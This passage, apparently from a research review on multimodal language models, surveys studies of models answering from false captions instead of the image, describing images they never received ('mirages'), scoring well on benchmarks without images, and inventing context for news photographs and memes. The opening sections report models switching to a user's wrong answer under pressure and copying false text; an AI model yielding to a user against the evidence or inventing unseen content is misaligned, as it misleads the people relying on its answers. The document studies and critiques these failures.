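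The researchers continued for up to four rounds, but only with questions that a model was still answering correctly, so accuracy could never recover. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy ended at 36.4%. The first message usually lowered accuracy the most. A reminder to examine the image carefully raised first-round accuracy by 4.4 to 8.6 percentage points in the four proprietary models, the only ones they tried it on.

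InternVL-3 often switched to the wrong option with high confidence. But the models could reply only with an option, so the experiment can't show whether they would have described a perched bird. A model might choose "sitting" to comply with the user and still describe a flying bird if asked for details.

### Describing the image before reading the text

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, asked whether it matters at what point a model receives the text. They call it "contextual sycophancy" when supplied text overrides the image. Their test set has 499 ordinary photographs and 499 generated images that break commonsense expectations, such as coffee with salt instead of sugar. For each image, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question and three accompanying sentences: one true, one false and one irrelevant. For the generated images, the false sentence described what one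 would normally expect.

Lai and Huang describe five kinds of error on the unusual images:

- **Prior override:** the model gives the commonsense answer, such as leftovers in a microwave that contains ice cream.
- **Text copying:** the model repeats the false sentence. GPT-5.1 answered "sugar" when the sentence mentioned sugar and the image showed salt.
- **Compromise:** the model mixes sources into an answer that fits none of them.
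- **Abstention:** the model notices the conflict but won't commit to what the image shows.
- **Granularity error:** the model recognises the general category but not the specific thing, such as "grasshopper or katydid" for a cricket.

None of the five is an invented link, perhaps because the short answers gave the models little room to explain one.

System-2 Visual Arbitration (S2VA) uses two separate calls to the same model. In the first, the model describes what is relevant in the image without receiving the accompanying text. In the second, it receives the question, the text and its own description, but not the image. Its instructions are to prefer the description if it conflicts with the text and the confidence reported in the first call was above 0.7. It may rely on the text if that confidence was below 0.4 or if, according to the description, the relevant evidence isn't visible.

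To separate the effect of hiding the text from the effect of using two calls, Lai and Huang also ran a version that showed the text in both. These are the accuracies on unusual images with false text:

| Model | Image and text together | Two calls, text in both | S2VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
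| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

For most of the models that improved, the two-call procedure contributed more to the gain than hiding the text did. Hiding the text raised GPT-5.1's score by a further 20.5 percentage points but lowered Kimi-K2.5's by 5.2. The first description alone was also not enough, scoring only 49.7% for GPT-5.1 when used directly as the answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single call raised GPT-5.1 to 48.1% but lowered Gemini 2.5 to 46.2%. Lai and Huang think that free-form reasoning can bring out visual evidence but can also let a model rationalise the text.

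The wording of the questions makes the very low scores hard to interpret. For a question about which utensil people typically use to eat soup, the answer counted as correct is "fork", because the image shows a fork. But "spoon" is the right answer to the question as written. GPT-5.1 scored only 26.3% on the unusual images without added text, so some of its apparent sycophancy may be a sensible reading of the question. S2VA's instructions put more weight on the image, which also tells the model what kind of answer will be counted as correct.

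S2VA helps most when false text would otherwise determine what the model reports seeing. It does harm when the model could have used the text to work out what to look for. Even a false sentence can help with that if it mentions the right part of the scene. With S2VA, Qwen3-Instruct described a burlap sack as thick, reddish-brown fur and reported no tool where there was a screwdriver, although it had identified both when given the text and image together. The second call couldn't correct these mistakes because it had no image.

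Accuracy also depends on the source of the text. When GPT-4o wrote new false sentences for 100 of the unusual images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with image and text together, compared with 7.9% on the full set. S2VA raised this to 85.0%, but three of the four models tested did better without it. Qwen3-Instruct scored 84.0% without S2VA and 68.0% with it. Lai and Huang therefore recommend testing with and without S2VA on a small sample of the intended material. None of their models is LLaVA-style in the narrow sense, so the same advice would apply before using S2VA with LLaVA.

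### When the image misleads

The image can also mislead the model. Han, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *The Instinctive Bias*, gave models questions that they could answer correctly from the text alone, then added a picture related to a wrong answer. For instance, one could ask for the capital of Australia and supply a photograph of Sydney. The models, including LLaVA, tended to answer incorrectly when shown the picture. The benchmark, CorrelationQA, has more than 7,000 question–answer pairs in 13 categories, each with several such pictures.

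A rule that always favours the image would make this problem worse. The photograph of Sydney is genuine and a model may describe it perfectly, but it has no bearing on which city is the capital. A rationale that cited the opera house would be partly grounded but still give a bad reason. The model has to judge both what the picture shows and whether it is relevant.

Some pictures in *The Instinctive Bias* show the wrong answer as written words, so false text can reach a model through the image encoder. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) studied this in video by printing a wrong answer on the frames. The added words lowered accuracy on one benchmark by 41.8 percentage points even for Qwen3-VL-235B, a very large model. Describing the image first offers no obvious protection, because the model has to describe the false words too.

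### Naming and locating the mismatch

Choosing the right answer doesn't require a model to say what is wrong with a caption. GAVEL, a benchmark introduced by Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026), in *GAVEL*, asks for an explanation of the error and a box around the part of the image that reveals it. The test set has 5,606 sentences about 2,569 images, with errors that came from captioning models and image generators. GPT-5 scored the explanations, and the researchers compared each box with one drawn by a person:

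IoU = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by either

If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is shifted 50 pixels to the right of the other, they share 5,000 square pixels and together cover 15,000. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.33, which passes a threshold of 0.3 but fails one of 0.5.

GPT-5's explanations scored 70 out of 100, but only 17.4% of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.5. Qwen3-VL-30B's explanations scored lower, at 62, but 22.8% of its boxes reached that threshold. A model can therefore describe a mismatch convincingly without marking the evidence accurately. Some of the difficulty may come from the task, since it isn't obvious where to draw the box when a caption mentions a dog that isn't in the picture. GPT-5 also scored its own explanations, which may have raised its result.

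GPT-5 received its lowest explanation score, 58, on sentences that contained no error. A request to explain what is wrong may lead it to hallucinate a mismatch between the image and a correct caption. The smaller InternVL-3.5, by contrast, scored 82 on correct sentences and 44 overall, perhaps because it often reported that nothing was wrong. Training on human explanations and boxes improved location far more than explanation, raising the share of boxes that reached 0.5 from 12.1% to 30.2% and the explanation score from 54 to 58.

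Some mismatches are visible only to someone who knows about the place or period. In *MIC*, Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to change one detail in a copy of each of 4,406 captioned news photographs. The details fall into nine types, including flags, clothing, gestures and signs. In a photograph of a protest in New Delhi, for example, they translated an English placard into German. The model has to decide whether the picture fits the caption and, if not, name the type of inconsistency, describe the detail and explain why it is wrong.

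LLaVA-OneVision named the right type in 9.3% of the altered pictures and GPT-5.4-mini in 11.5%. These figures are low partly because a model that classifies the picture as fitting the claim doesn't name a type. Zeng and colleagues built MIC by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, first on worked examples and then with rewards for each part of the reply. MIC named the right type in 89.8% of cases, and in 78.7% when the inserted details, such as new flags or brands, were absent from training.

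MIC might have learned to recognise edited pictures as well as inconsistent ones, because all the inconsistent pictures, and none of the consistent ones, had been edited with an image generator. It did worse on pictures from a different generator, though still better than the other models. Its accuracy at identifying the type of inconsistency is better evidence of understanding than its overall verdicts, because recognising an edit wouldn't by itself reveal whether a flag or a uniform had changed.

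The training rewarded descriptions and explanations for similarity in meaning to reference texts, which tests plausibility more than grounding. Zeng and colleagues examined 30 of MIC's failures and found five in which the description cited a feature that wasn't in the image. Another nine attributed a detail to the wrong country or brand, fifteen missed the altered detail, and one described something that hadn't changed. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often MIC's correct verdicts come with invented evidence.

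### Asking why a picture and a caption belong together

A model has more freedom to invent a link between a true photograph and a false claim, because there may be no wrong detail to find. *CMIE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied such pairs using NewsCLIPpings, which combines real news photographs with captions from other stories. Asked directly whether a pair was misleading, GPT-4o accepted 89% of the true pairs but detected only 76% of the false ones. It tended to accept a pair if the image and caption had some connection and no obvious error.

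One false pair combines a caption about a school in Bristol that values playground games with a photograph of children holding flags and a baton. The photograph comes from coverage of the Commonwealth Games baton relay. LEMMA, an existing method that searches the web for evidence, classified the pair as matching, and its rationale included the suggestion that the photograph might come from a separate school event. This link is cautiously worded but invented, since neither the photograph nor the caption supports it, and it helped to justify the wrong verdict.

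CMIE, the method Li, Wu and colleagues propose, first asks GPT-4o for such a link: it must give a reason why the image and text appear together and score the connection from 0 to 10. GPT-4o then rates the relevance of the titles of web pages that contain the photograph, and uses all this information to make a final decision. The Bristol pair received 8 out of 10 at the first step, but the page titles about the Commonwealth Games led to the right verdict.

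At the first step, GPT-4o wrongly found a strong connection in 1,278 false pairs and a weak one in only 36 true pairs. If these come from the full test set of 7,264 pairs and half of those are false, the error rates are about 35% for false pairs and 1% for true pairs. One would expect this imbalance if asking why two things belong together encourages a model to produce a reason even when there isn't one.

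This doesn't prove that the question itself causes the model to invent details, because Li, Wu and colleagues didn't ask a neutral version of the question about the same pairs and compare the scores. The false captions in NewsCLIPpings are also chosen to suit the photographs, so a high score may reflect a real similarity of subject, as children with flags could well be at a school event. To show that the question is the cause, a researcher would have to ask about the same pairs with and without the word "why" and count the unsupported statements in each set of replies.

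Asking GPT-4o for the link did improve its final verdicts when it also had the page titles. Accuracy was 85% with the titles alone and 87% with the link added. It rose to 90% when GPT-4o rated how relevant each title was to the proposed link, and to 91% with a list of people, places and other entities associated with the photograph. The titles could contradict a link that the photograph and caption did not rule out. Even so, CMIE detected only 70% of the false pairs that had received a strong connection at the first step and accepted the rest, roughly 380, as true.

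## Rationales written without the image or the text

Sometimes a model receives only an image or only a caption because an upload failed, a program dropped the attachment or the user forgot to include the other. When the image is missing, the model may produce a mirage, describing a picture it never received as confidently as one it did.

### Four kinds of missing input

The right response depends on what is missing. If a user asks what is unusual about the ironing photograph but no image arrives, the model should reply that it has no photograph and ask for one.

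An entirely black picture is a blank image. The model should report that the picture is black, and it can add that the upload may have failed.

A prompt can also refer to an image that it doesn't include. A patient's record might include the sentence "MRI data are available" but no scan. The model should point out that the scan is missing, but it can still answer from the rest of the record if that is enough. The sentence about the MRI shouldn't affect the diagnosis.

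Finally, the prompt may include the photograph but not its caption. The model can still describe the man and the taxi, but if asked why the caption is funny, it should request the caption rather than make one up.

A guess is acceptable if the user wants one, the model labels it as a guess, and the reasons given for it come only from general knowledge and the input the model received. "No photograph arrived, but people usually iron indoors, so the location may be unusual" meets these conditions, but "The man is ironing on a taxi" does not, even if it is true. A guessed diagnosis is harder to justify, because someone may overlook the label and act on it. Other questions don't require a guess. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and attaches a photograph of Sydney that fails to upload, the model can answer "Canberra" and mention the missing picture.

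### Answers about pictures that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured how often models fail to detect a missing image. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions about images, with no images attached. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, ranging from chest X-rays and birds to circuit diagrams and handwriting. GPT-5 checked each answer for uncertainty or mention of a missing image, and the researchers counted answers with neither as mirages.

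The frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. GPT-5 counted answers as mirages without checking whether they described anything, so a bare wrong answer also counted. The rate is therefore better evidence of how often models overlook a missing image than of how much detail they invent.

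The invented details could be very specific. Gemini-3-Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a slide as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as heart muscle, and both described structures that supposedly supported their answers.

The models detected missing images more often in the developers' own chat apps than through the API. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt produced similar mirage rates in both. Apparently, the statement that an image was attached led the models to describe one.

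The required answer format also matters. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer about 34% of the time. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 54% of the time under lenient output rules and 88.8% under strict ones, such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI concluded that the newer model put following the format ahead of declining to answer. A prompt that allows only an integer gives the model no permitted way to report a missing chart, so the prompt should include one. Format is only part of the explanation, though, since the newer model attempted more answers than GPT-5.1 Thinking even under lenient rules.

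### A bias towards disease

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a mole, a heart tracing, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They made each request 200 times, each time saying that there was one attachment but not supplying it. "Normal" and the absence of any diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together were considerably more common. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

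The wording of the request may have contributed to this. Asking for a "final diagnosis" suggests there is something to diagnose, and people seldom send a picture of a mole unless it worries them. A neutral question might produce fewer diagnoses of disease. Asked in a Phantom-0 question whether a chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, GPT-5 described clear lungs and a normal heart. That mirage could be just as harmful if it reassured someone who was ill.

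### High scores without the images

Models can also score well on established benchmarks without the images. Asadi and colleagues compare accuracy with and without them:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without the images. That is an accuracy of 43.8%, compared with 61.5% with the images. Its mirage score, the first figure divided by the second, is 71%. Four frontier models had average mirage scores of about 70% to 80% across six benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical ones were generally near the top.

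These scores include lucky guesses. Tossing a coin would correctly answer half of the yes-or-no questions in VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark. If a model scored 75% with the images, random answers alone would give it a mirage score of 67%. Asadi and colleagues also state that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy that images added, but their own counts for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA contradict this. The model scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 percentage points.

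A text-only model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. This is weak evidence of medical skill, because the model trained on questions from the same benchmark and could learn patterns in how they were written. The result is more worrying for rationales, because some of the model's explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations even though it had never processed an X-ray.

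Models also behave differently when told that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, then repeated the questions, this time telling it that the image had been removed and that it should guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

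They suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while one that answers as if it had the image also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. If so, asking a model to guess will miss some questions it can answer without the image. But the added instruction also asked for a written reason and followed a prompt to answer from the image, and either could have lowered accuracy. They tried this only with GPT-5.1.

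### Removing the questions that models can answer anyway

B-Clean is a method by Asadi and colleagues for filtering a benchmark so that it depends more on the images. Each model first answers every question without the images. The researchers remove any question that at least one model gets right, then test all the models on the rest with the images restored. Applying this to three models left about a quarter of each benchmark:

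| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The arrows show accuracy with images before and after filtering. Second and third place swapped on two of the benchmarks, but the new gaps were only about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM.

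B-Clean also removes good questions by accident. If three models each chose at random from five options, the probability that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a benchmark even if every question required the image.

The remaining questions are unusual too, because every model got them wrong without the image. The wording of some probably suggests a wrong answer, which could help explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing on MicroVQA. Because the choice of models determines which questions remain, Asadi and colleagues recommend using the results only to compare those models with one another.

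### Can answer without the image, or ignores it

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. A model asked for the colour of a banana without a picture will probably answer "yellow". It may answer "blue" when the picture shows a blue banana, as LLaVA-1.5 usually did when Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested it.

Modality ablation, which means removing or replacing the image or text to see whether the output changes, can test both possibilities. Removing the image shows what the model can do without it. Replacing the image with one that calls for a different answer tests whether the model uses the image it is given. If the answer changes accordingly, the image had an effect, but if it stays the same, the model may have ignored the new image or misread it. A test of rationales should also compare the stated reasons, since a model could repeat its answer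 but describe the new image correctly.

The comparison has to use the same model throughout. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, a survey of models that neglect one of their inputs, warn against comparing a text-only model with a separate vision-language model, because the image encoder adds trainable parameters that may improve performance even if the images are irrelevant. One alternative they describe, the Perceptual Score, shuffles the images or texts among the test examples and measures how much accuracy falls.

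Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages inside models that had the image. They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model declined to answer without the image. They also had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times, and looked for questions where the label changed with the wording. This gave them pairs with the same image and almost the same question but different labels.

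They then trained probes to predict the label from the model's internal vectors. On VQA-RAD, the basic probe was correct 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was correct 62% and 59% of the time. The internal vectors therefore seem to contain some information about mirage-like behaviour beyond the wording.

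A different probe, which used the change in the vectors when the image was removed, reached 97% and 96%. But the labels already depended on how much the response changed without the image, and some of the vectors came from the words of the response itself, so a high score was partly built into the test. The labels also can't fully separate ignoring an image from using it. A model that read a scan correctly would count as mirage-like if it would have guessed the same answer in similar words without the scan.

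Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, which they call "textual biases", the model answers from patterns in the question without using visual information. In the other, "spurious images", it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that. To estimate how much the question alone helps, they use the Prior Harnessing Index:

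PHI = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

A positive value means the question makes the correct answer more likely. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the probes had worked best. The researchers interpret this as a sign that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from spurious images, because the questions give so little help. However, separating the other benchmarks' questions by whether a person would need the image didn't make the labels easier to predict. The researchers describe the distinction between the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis. If it is right, removing clues from the text would help with only one kind.

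### Blank and mismatched images

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 question-image pairs. Each question came with its own image, another image from the same field, an image from a different field, or a black image. For example, a chest X-ray question might come with another patient's X-ray or a scanned document.

They report mirages as a share of all the cases. Only three quarters of the cases had an unsuitable image, so the highest possible rate was 75%. Dividing by 0.75 gives the share of unsuitable images that a model accepted:

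| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to classify the image first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 100% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.9% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 15.3% |

The second prompt asked the model to answer and to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank. A low acceptance rate for unsuitable images isn't always a good sign under this prompt. Phi-3.5-Vision accepted only 11.9% of them because it called nearly every image unrelated.

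The ordinary-prompt figures are probably too high, because the judge checked only whether the response expressed uncertainty. A model that confidently and correctly described the wrong image would have counted as producing a mirage. The developers of the three frontier models have since released newer ones, which the test doesn't cover.

### Why ordinary training does so little to prevent mirages

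Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models learn. Training tries to reduce a model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They compare an ideal model that reads the image with one that ignores it and makes the best possible use of the question:

extra loss from ignoring the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

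H measures the uncertainty about the answer A, given either the question Q alone or the question and the image V. Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training images are yellow and 5% are green, and the image always shows which color is correct. The uncertainty is zero with the image and 0.29 bits without it, so ignoring the image adds only 0.29 bits to the average loss. If half the bananas were green, ignoring it would add 1 bit.

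The penalty for ignoring the image is therefore small when the question makes the answer easy to predict. Across the ten fields that Ahmed and colleagues studied, having the image raised accuracy by anywhere from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. Even a small penalty still favours reading the image, so the argument explains why training might fail to correct a model that ignores images, but it doesn't show that this failure is inevitable.

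The second part of the argument is that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalizes a model for answering confidently about one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model instead answers as though it had the image most likely to accompany the question. Images are often included in training collections because they show something noteworthy, so this could explain the bias towards disease. However, Ahmed and colleagues assume in their proof that the model fills in the image this way. Some datasets also contain examples that could teach a model to decline, such as the unanswerable questions in VizWiz.

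An experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B supports the argument more strongly. Training the model further only on questions with the correct images raised its mirage rate on unsuitable images from 44.7% to 96.4%.

### Training models to decline

The proposed remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the connecting network to match each question with its own image more closely than with others. The second trains the language model on four versions of each question, which pair it with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from another field. The model learns to answer normally when the image is correct and otherwise to decline, explaining that the image is blank or doesn't show what the question asks about. The 3,000 training questions yield 12,000 examples.

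Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models with TIDE, some of them more than once, for a total of 15 trained versions. In every version, the share of unsuitable images that produced mirages fell, from a range of 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% after. For LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, it fell from 49.4% to 15.3%, while accuracy on the correct images rose from 28.0% to 34.5%.

The type of image made a large difference. These are the average results for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

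| Image supplied | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Black picture: mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image from another field: mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same field: mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image: wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A wrong image from the same field is the hardest to catch because it can look much like the right one. Two human annotators also had difficulty, disagreeing about 46 of 140 responses to such images, compared with 13 of 140 responses to black images.

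Training also makes the models decline some questions that they could have answered. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of the correct images, depending on which of the four runs was tested. One version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, at 2.9%, but declined 44.3% of the correct images.

Experiments with different training examples show that the unsuitable images were essential. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still had a mirage rate of 77.3% after being trained to decline unanswerable questions about correct images. Adding black pictures to ordinary examples eliminated mirages about black pictures, but the model still produced mirages for 91.6% of wrong images from either field. The overall rate was 6.1% when training included all the types.

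The first stage contributed much less. On its own, it usually made mirages more common, and a version closer to the mathematical argument left them about as common as before. The results therefore support the second part of that argument, about what is missing from the training data, more than the first part.

TIDE also worked on images and questions from the broader MMStar benchmark, where it lowered the mirage rate from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. But it made no clear difference on HallusionBench, so learning to decline doesn't necessarily help a model interpret a suitable image. All the unsuitable inputs in the mirage tests included some image, even if it was only black, so it is unclear whether the trained models would notice a missing image.

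### When a prompt mentions a brain scan

Mentioning an image in a prompt can change a model's diagnosis even if no image is provided. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) gave 12 open models written records from two clinical studies. For one study, the models had to identify which participants had major depression. Some prompts also included a statement that MRI information was available, but no actual MRI information.

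They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of depressed participants that a model identifies with the share of its depression diagnoses that are correct. These are the scores of the two models that changed most, without any images:

| Statement added to the record | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.064 |
| MRI information is available | 0.728 | 0.480 |
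| Functional MRI data are available | 0.702 | 0.361 |
| A comment about the weather | 0.056 | 0.031 |

No functional MRI data (measurements of brain activity) were supplied either. A comment about the weather didn't help, so the improvement wasn't simply due to a longer prompt.

The scores overstate the improvement. Of the 1,772 participants, 701 had depression, so a model that diagnosed everyone with depression would score 0.57. The two models initially diagnosed very few people, and mentioning an MRI made them assign a higher probability of depression to both the depressed and the healthy participants. Much of the gain could come from this shift. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored well above 0.57, so it distinguished between the groups to some extent, but it must have used the written record to do so.

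Supplying the MRI pictures and measurements left the model's score almost unchanged, at 0.723. Replacing the brain scan with an unrelated picture, such as one of a dog, didn't consistently lower performance across the 12 models, which included the 4-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Mentioning an MRI had a much smaller effect on larger models. In the second study, on cognitive decline, mentioning one made several models worse.

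A clinical psychologist rated 48 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's rationales from the depression study. Those written with the MRI materials averaged about 2.8 out of 4 for faithfulness, compared with 2.1 for those written from the record alone. Both sets included clinical details that the psychologist couldn't verify. Ratings from one person are limited evidence, but they suggest that supplying a scan can make a rationale more convincing without making it reliable.

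Vu and Balloccu then trained the model to prefer rationales that didn't mention MRI findings. The mentions disappeared, but the score fell from 0.728 to 0.496 with the MRI statement and rose from 0.153 to 0.459 without it. The training penalised every mention of a scan, invented or accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether this weakened the statement's influence on the diagnosis or taught the model to avoid certain words and lose useful information along with them.

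### When the text is missing

There is much less evidence on missing text. Phantom-0 and the tests by Miah and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues all keep the question and change only the image. Sim and colleagues describe one experiment on models that follow written directions through a visual environment. Hiding the words sharply reduced performance, but hiding all the visual information didn't. This is good evidence that the models depended on the text, but the experiment didn't test whether they would invent missing text.

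LLaVA's invented punchline for the chicken-nugget meme suggests that models can write a rationale without the text, although in that case the real wording was in the picture. A more direct test would be to give a model the ironing photograph without its caption, ask why the caption is funny, and count the replies that quote or describe a caption.

Sim and colleagues also discuss a study in which radiologists who labelled scans disagreed significantly with others who labelled the written reports, partly because only the reports came with the patients' clinical history. A model that receives only a scan lacks that history too. If its rationale mentions a persistent cough or a previous operation, those details are invented, however well they fit the scan.

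## Inaccurate contextualisation

Inaccurate contextualisation occurs when a rationale describes visible content correctly but assigns it an event, place, time, intention or cultural meaning that the evidence does not support. For example, a model might report that a man is ironing on the back of a yellow taxi, then explain that he is protesting against the price of laundry. Nothing in the photograph supports the protest, so the rationale is hallucinated even though the description is grounded.

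Models can misinterpret cultural references in the same way. *MemeBench* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) describes a meme of an ancient Chinese official holding an Oscar statuette. The official is the strategist Zhuge Liang, mourning the general Zhou Yu, and the joke is that his grief is a performance. One model described the official and the statuette correctly but read the scene as political scheming.

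A model may also mistake the target of a joke. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave four models a meme that mocks a child with cancer. All four classified it as not hateful, and LLaVA-7B's rationale described it as a harmless joke about the man in the picture.

### Similar errors with other causes

A perception error can also produce a wrong story, but in that case the mistake comes before the interpretation. *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture in which a finger lifts a cat's nose and the cat's mouth opens. The model Aya-32B reported a finger over the cat's mouth and interpreted it as a sign to keep quiet, which would be a sensible reading if the finger were there.

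Inaccurate contextualisation occurs when a model fills a gap in its knowledge with an invented story. Missing knowledge alone leaves a rationale incomplete but not necessarily false. For example, a model that doesn't recognise Zhuge Liang could write only that a man in historical dress is holding a film award.

A model that omits context from its rationale may still have the relevant knowledge. Chowdhury and colleagues showed LLaVA-7B a meme that paired a joke about the Holocaust with a black-and-white photograph. The model recognised Nazi soldiers when the prompt contained no worked examples, but when given three examples about other memes, it mentioned only people "possibly from a past era" and called the meme not hateful.

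A reasonable inference is acceptable if the rationale presents it as an inference, as with guesses about a missing image. For the ironing photograph, "Possibly New York, because of the yellow taxi" is acceptable, but "This happened in New York in 2015" is not.

### Dating and placing news photographs

News photographs allow a firmer test than memes because a date or place usually has one right answer. *Image, Tell me your story!* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024), an early study of this problem, used five questions that fact-checkers ask: whether the image has appeared before, who made it, when, where and why. One photograph in the study had circulated as showing an Indian plane evacuating people from Kabul in 2021, but fact-checkers traced it to an American plane in the Philippines in 2013. A model could describe the passengers accurately and still accept the false account of where and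 when the photograph was taken.

Tonglet and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4 each image along with text from up to three web pages that had used it, then sorted the answers for 100 test images by hand. LLaVA answered correctly in 13.6% of cases and partly correctly in 18.6%, often by giving only a year or country when the full answer was more specific. GPT-4 answered correctly in 20.4% and partly correctly in 11.6%, so about 32% of each model's answers were at least partly correct.

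GPT-4 replied that it didn't have enough information in 30.6% of cases, correctly in two-thirds of them. A content filter blocked another 13.7% of its answers. LLaVA seldom abstained and had no such filter, so it gave more wrong answers based on the image and the web pages.

The scoring of dates could make this habit look like a strength. For a single date, the formula was:

date score = 1 / (1 + years between the answer and the true date)

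A guess that is off by two years scores 0.33, while an answer of "unknown" scores 0. On the full test set, LLaVA averaged 39.4% and GPT-4 19.9%, although GPT-4 gave the exact date slightly more often (6.3% against 5.1%). Partial credit for guesses is reasonable if the purpose is to help a fact-checker narrow the search, but it is a poor way to test whether a model invents context.

### COVE: the context first, then the caption

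A model that receives a photograph and a caption together may treat the caption as the context. Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, separated the two jobs. Their method works out where the photograph comes from and only then judges the caption:

1. A reverse image search looks for web pages with the same photograph and collects their captions. If these already match or contradict the caption closely enough, simple rules settle the verdict.
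2. The program looks for people, places and things with Wikipedia pages that resemble the photograph.
3. LLaVA-NeXT describes the whole image, the people and the individual objects.
4. Meta's language model Llama 3 uses this evidence to fill in seven items: source, date, location, motivation, people, things and event. It writes "Unknown" if the evidence doesn't contain the answer.
5. If the date or location is missing, Llama 3 writes up to three questions that might reveal it and answers them from Wikipedia. For a photograph of a president's inauguration, it could ask when that president took office.
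6. A language model compares the caption with the seven items and judges it accurate or out of context.

The separation isn't complete, because names in the caption go onto the list of possible Wikipedia matches in the second step. The program keeps a name if the photograph looks similar enough, so a false caption could still introduce the wrong person.

Tonglet and colleagues tested COVE on the artificially mismatched news pairs of NewsCLIPpings and on 5Pils-OOC, a set of 624 fact-checked photographs with one true and one false caption each. These are the shares of captions that Llama 3 judged correctly:

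| Context supplied for the verdict | NewsCLIPpings | 5Pils-OOC |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by COVE | 86.7% | 58.2% |
| True context | 95.1% | 95.9% |

Using its own predicted context on 5Pils-OOC, COVE caught 83.3% of the false captions but accepted only 33.0% of the true ones. Replacing the predictions with the true context removed nearly all of the errors on true captions. Part of that improvement comes from how the captions were made, because GPT-4 wrote the true ones from the same context items. The false captions are a fairer test, and Llama 3 caught 92.1% of them when given the true context.

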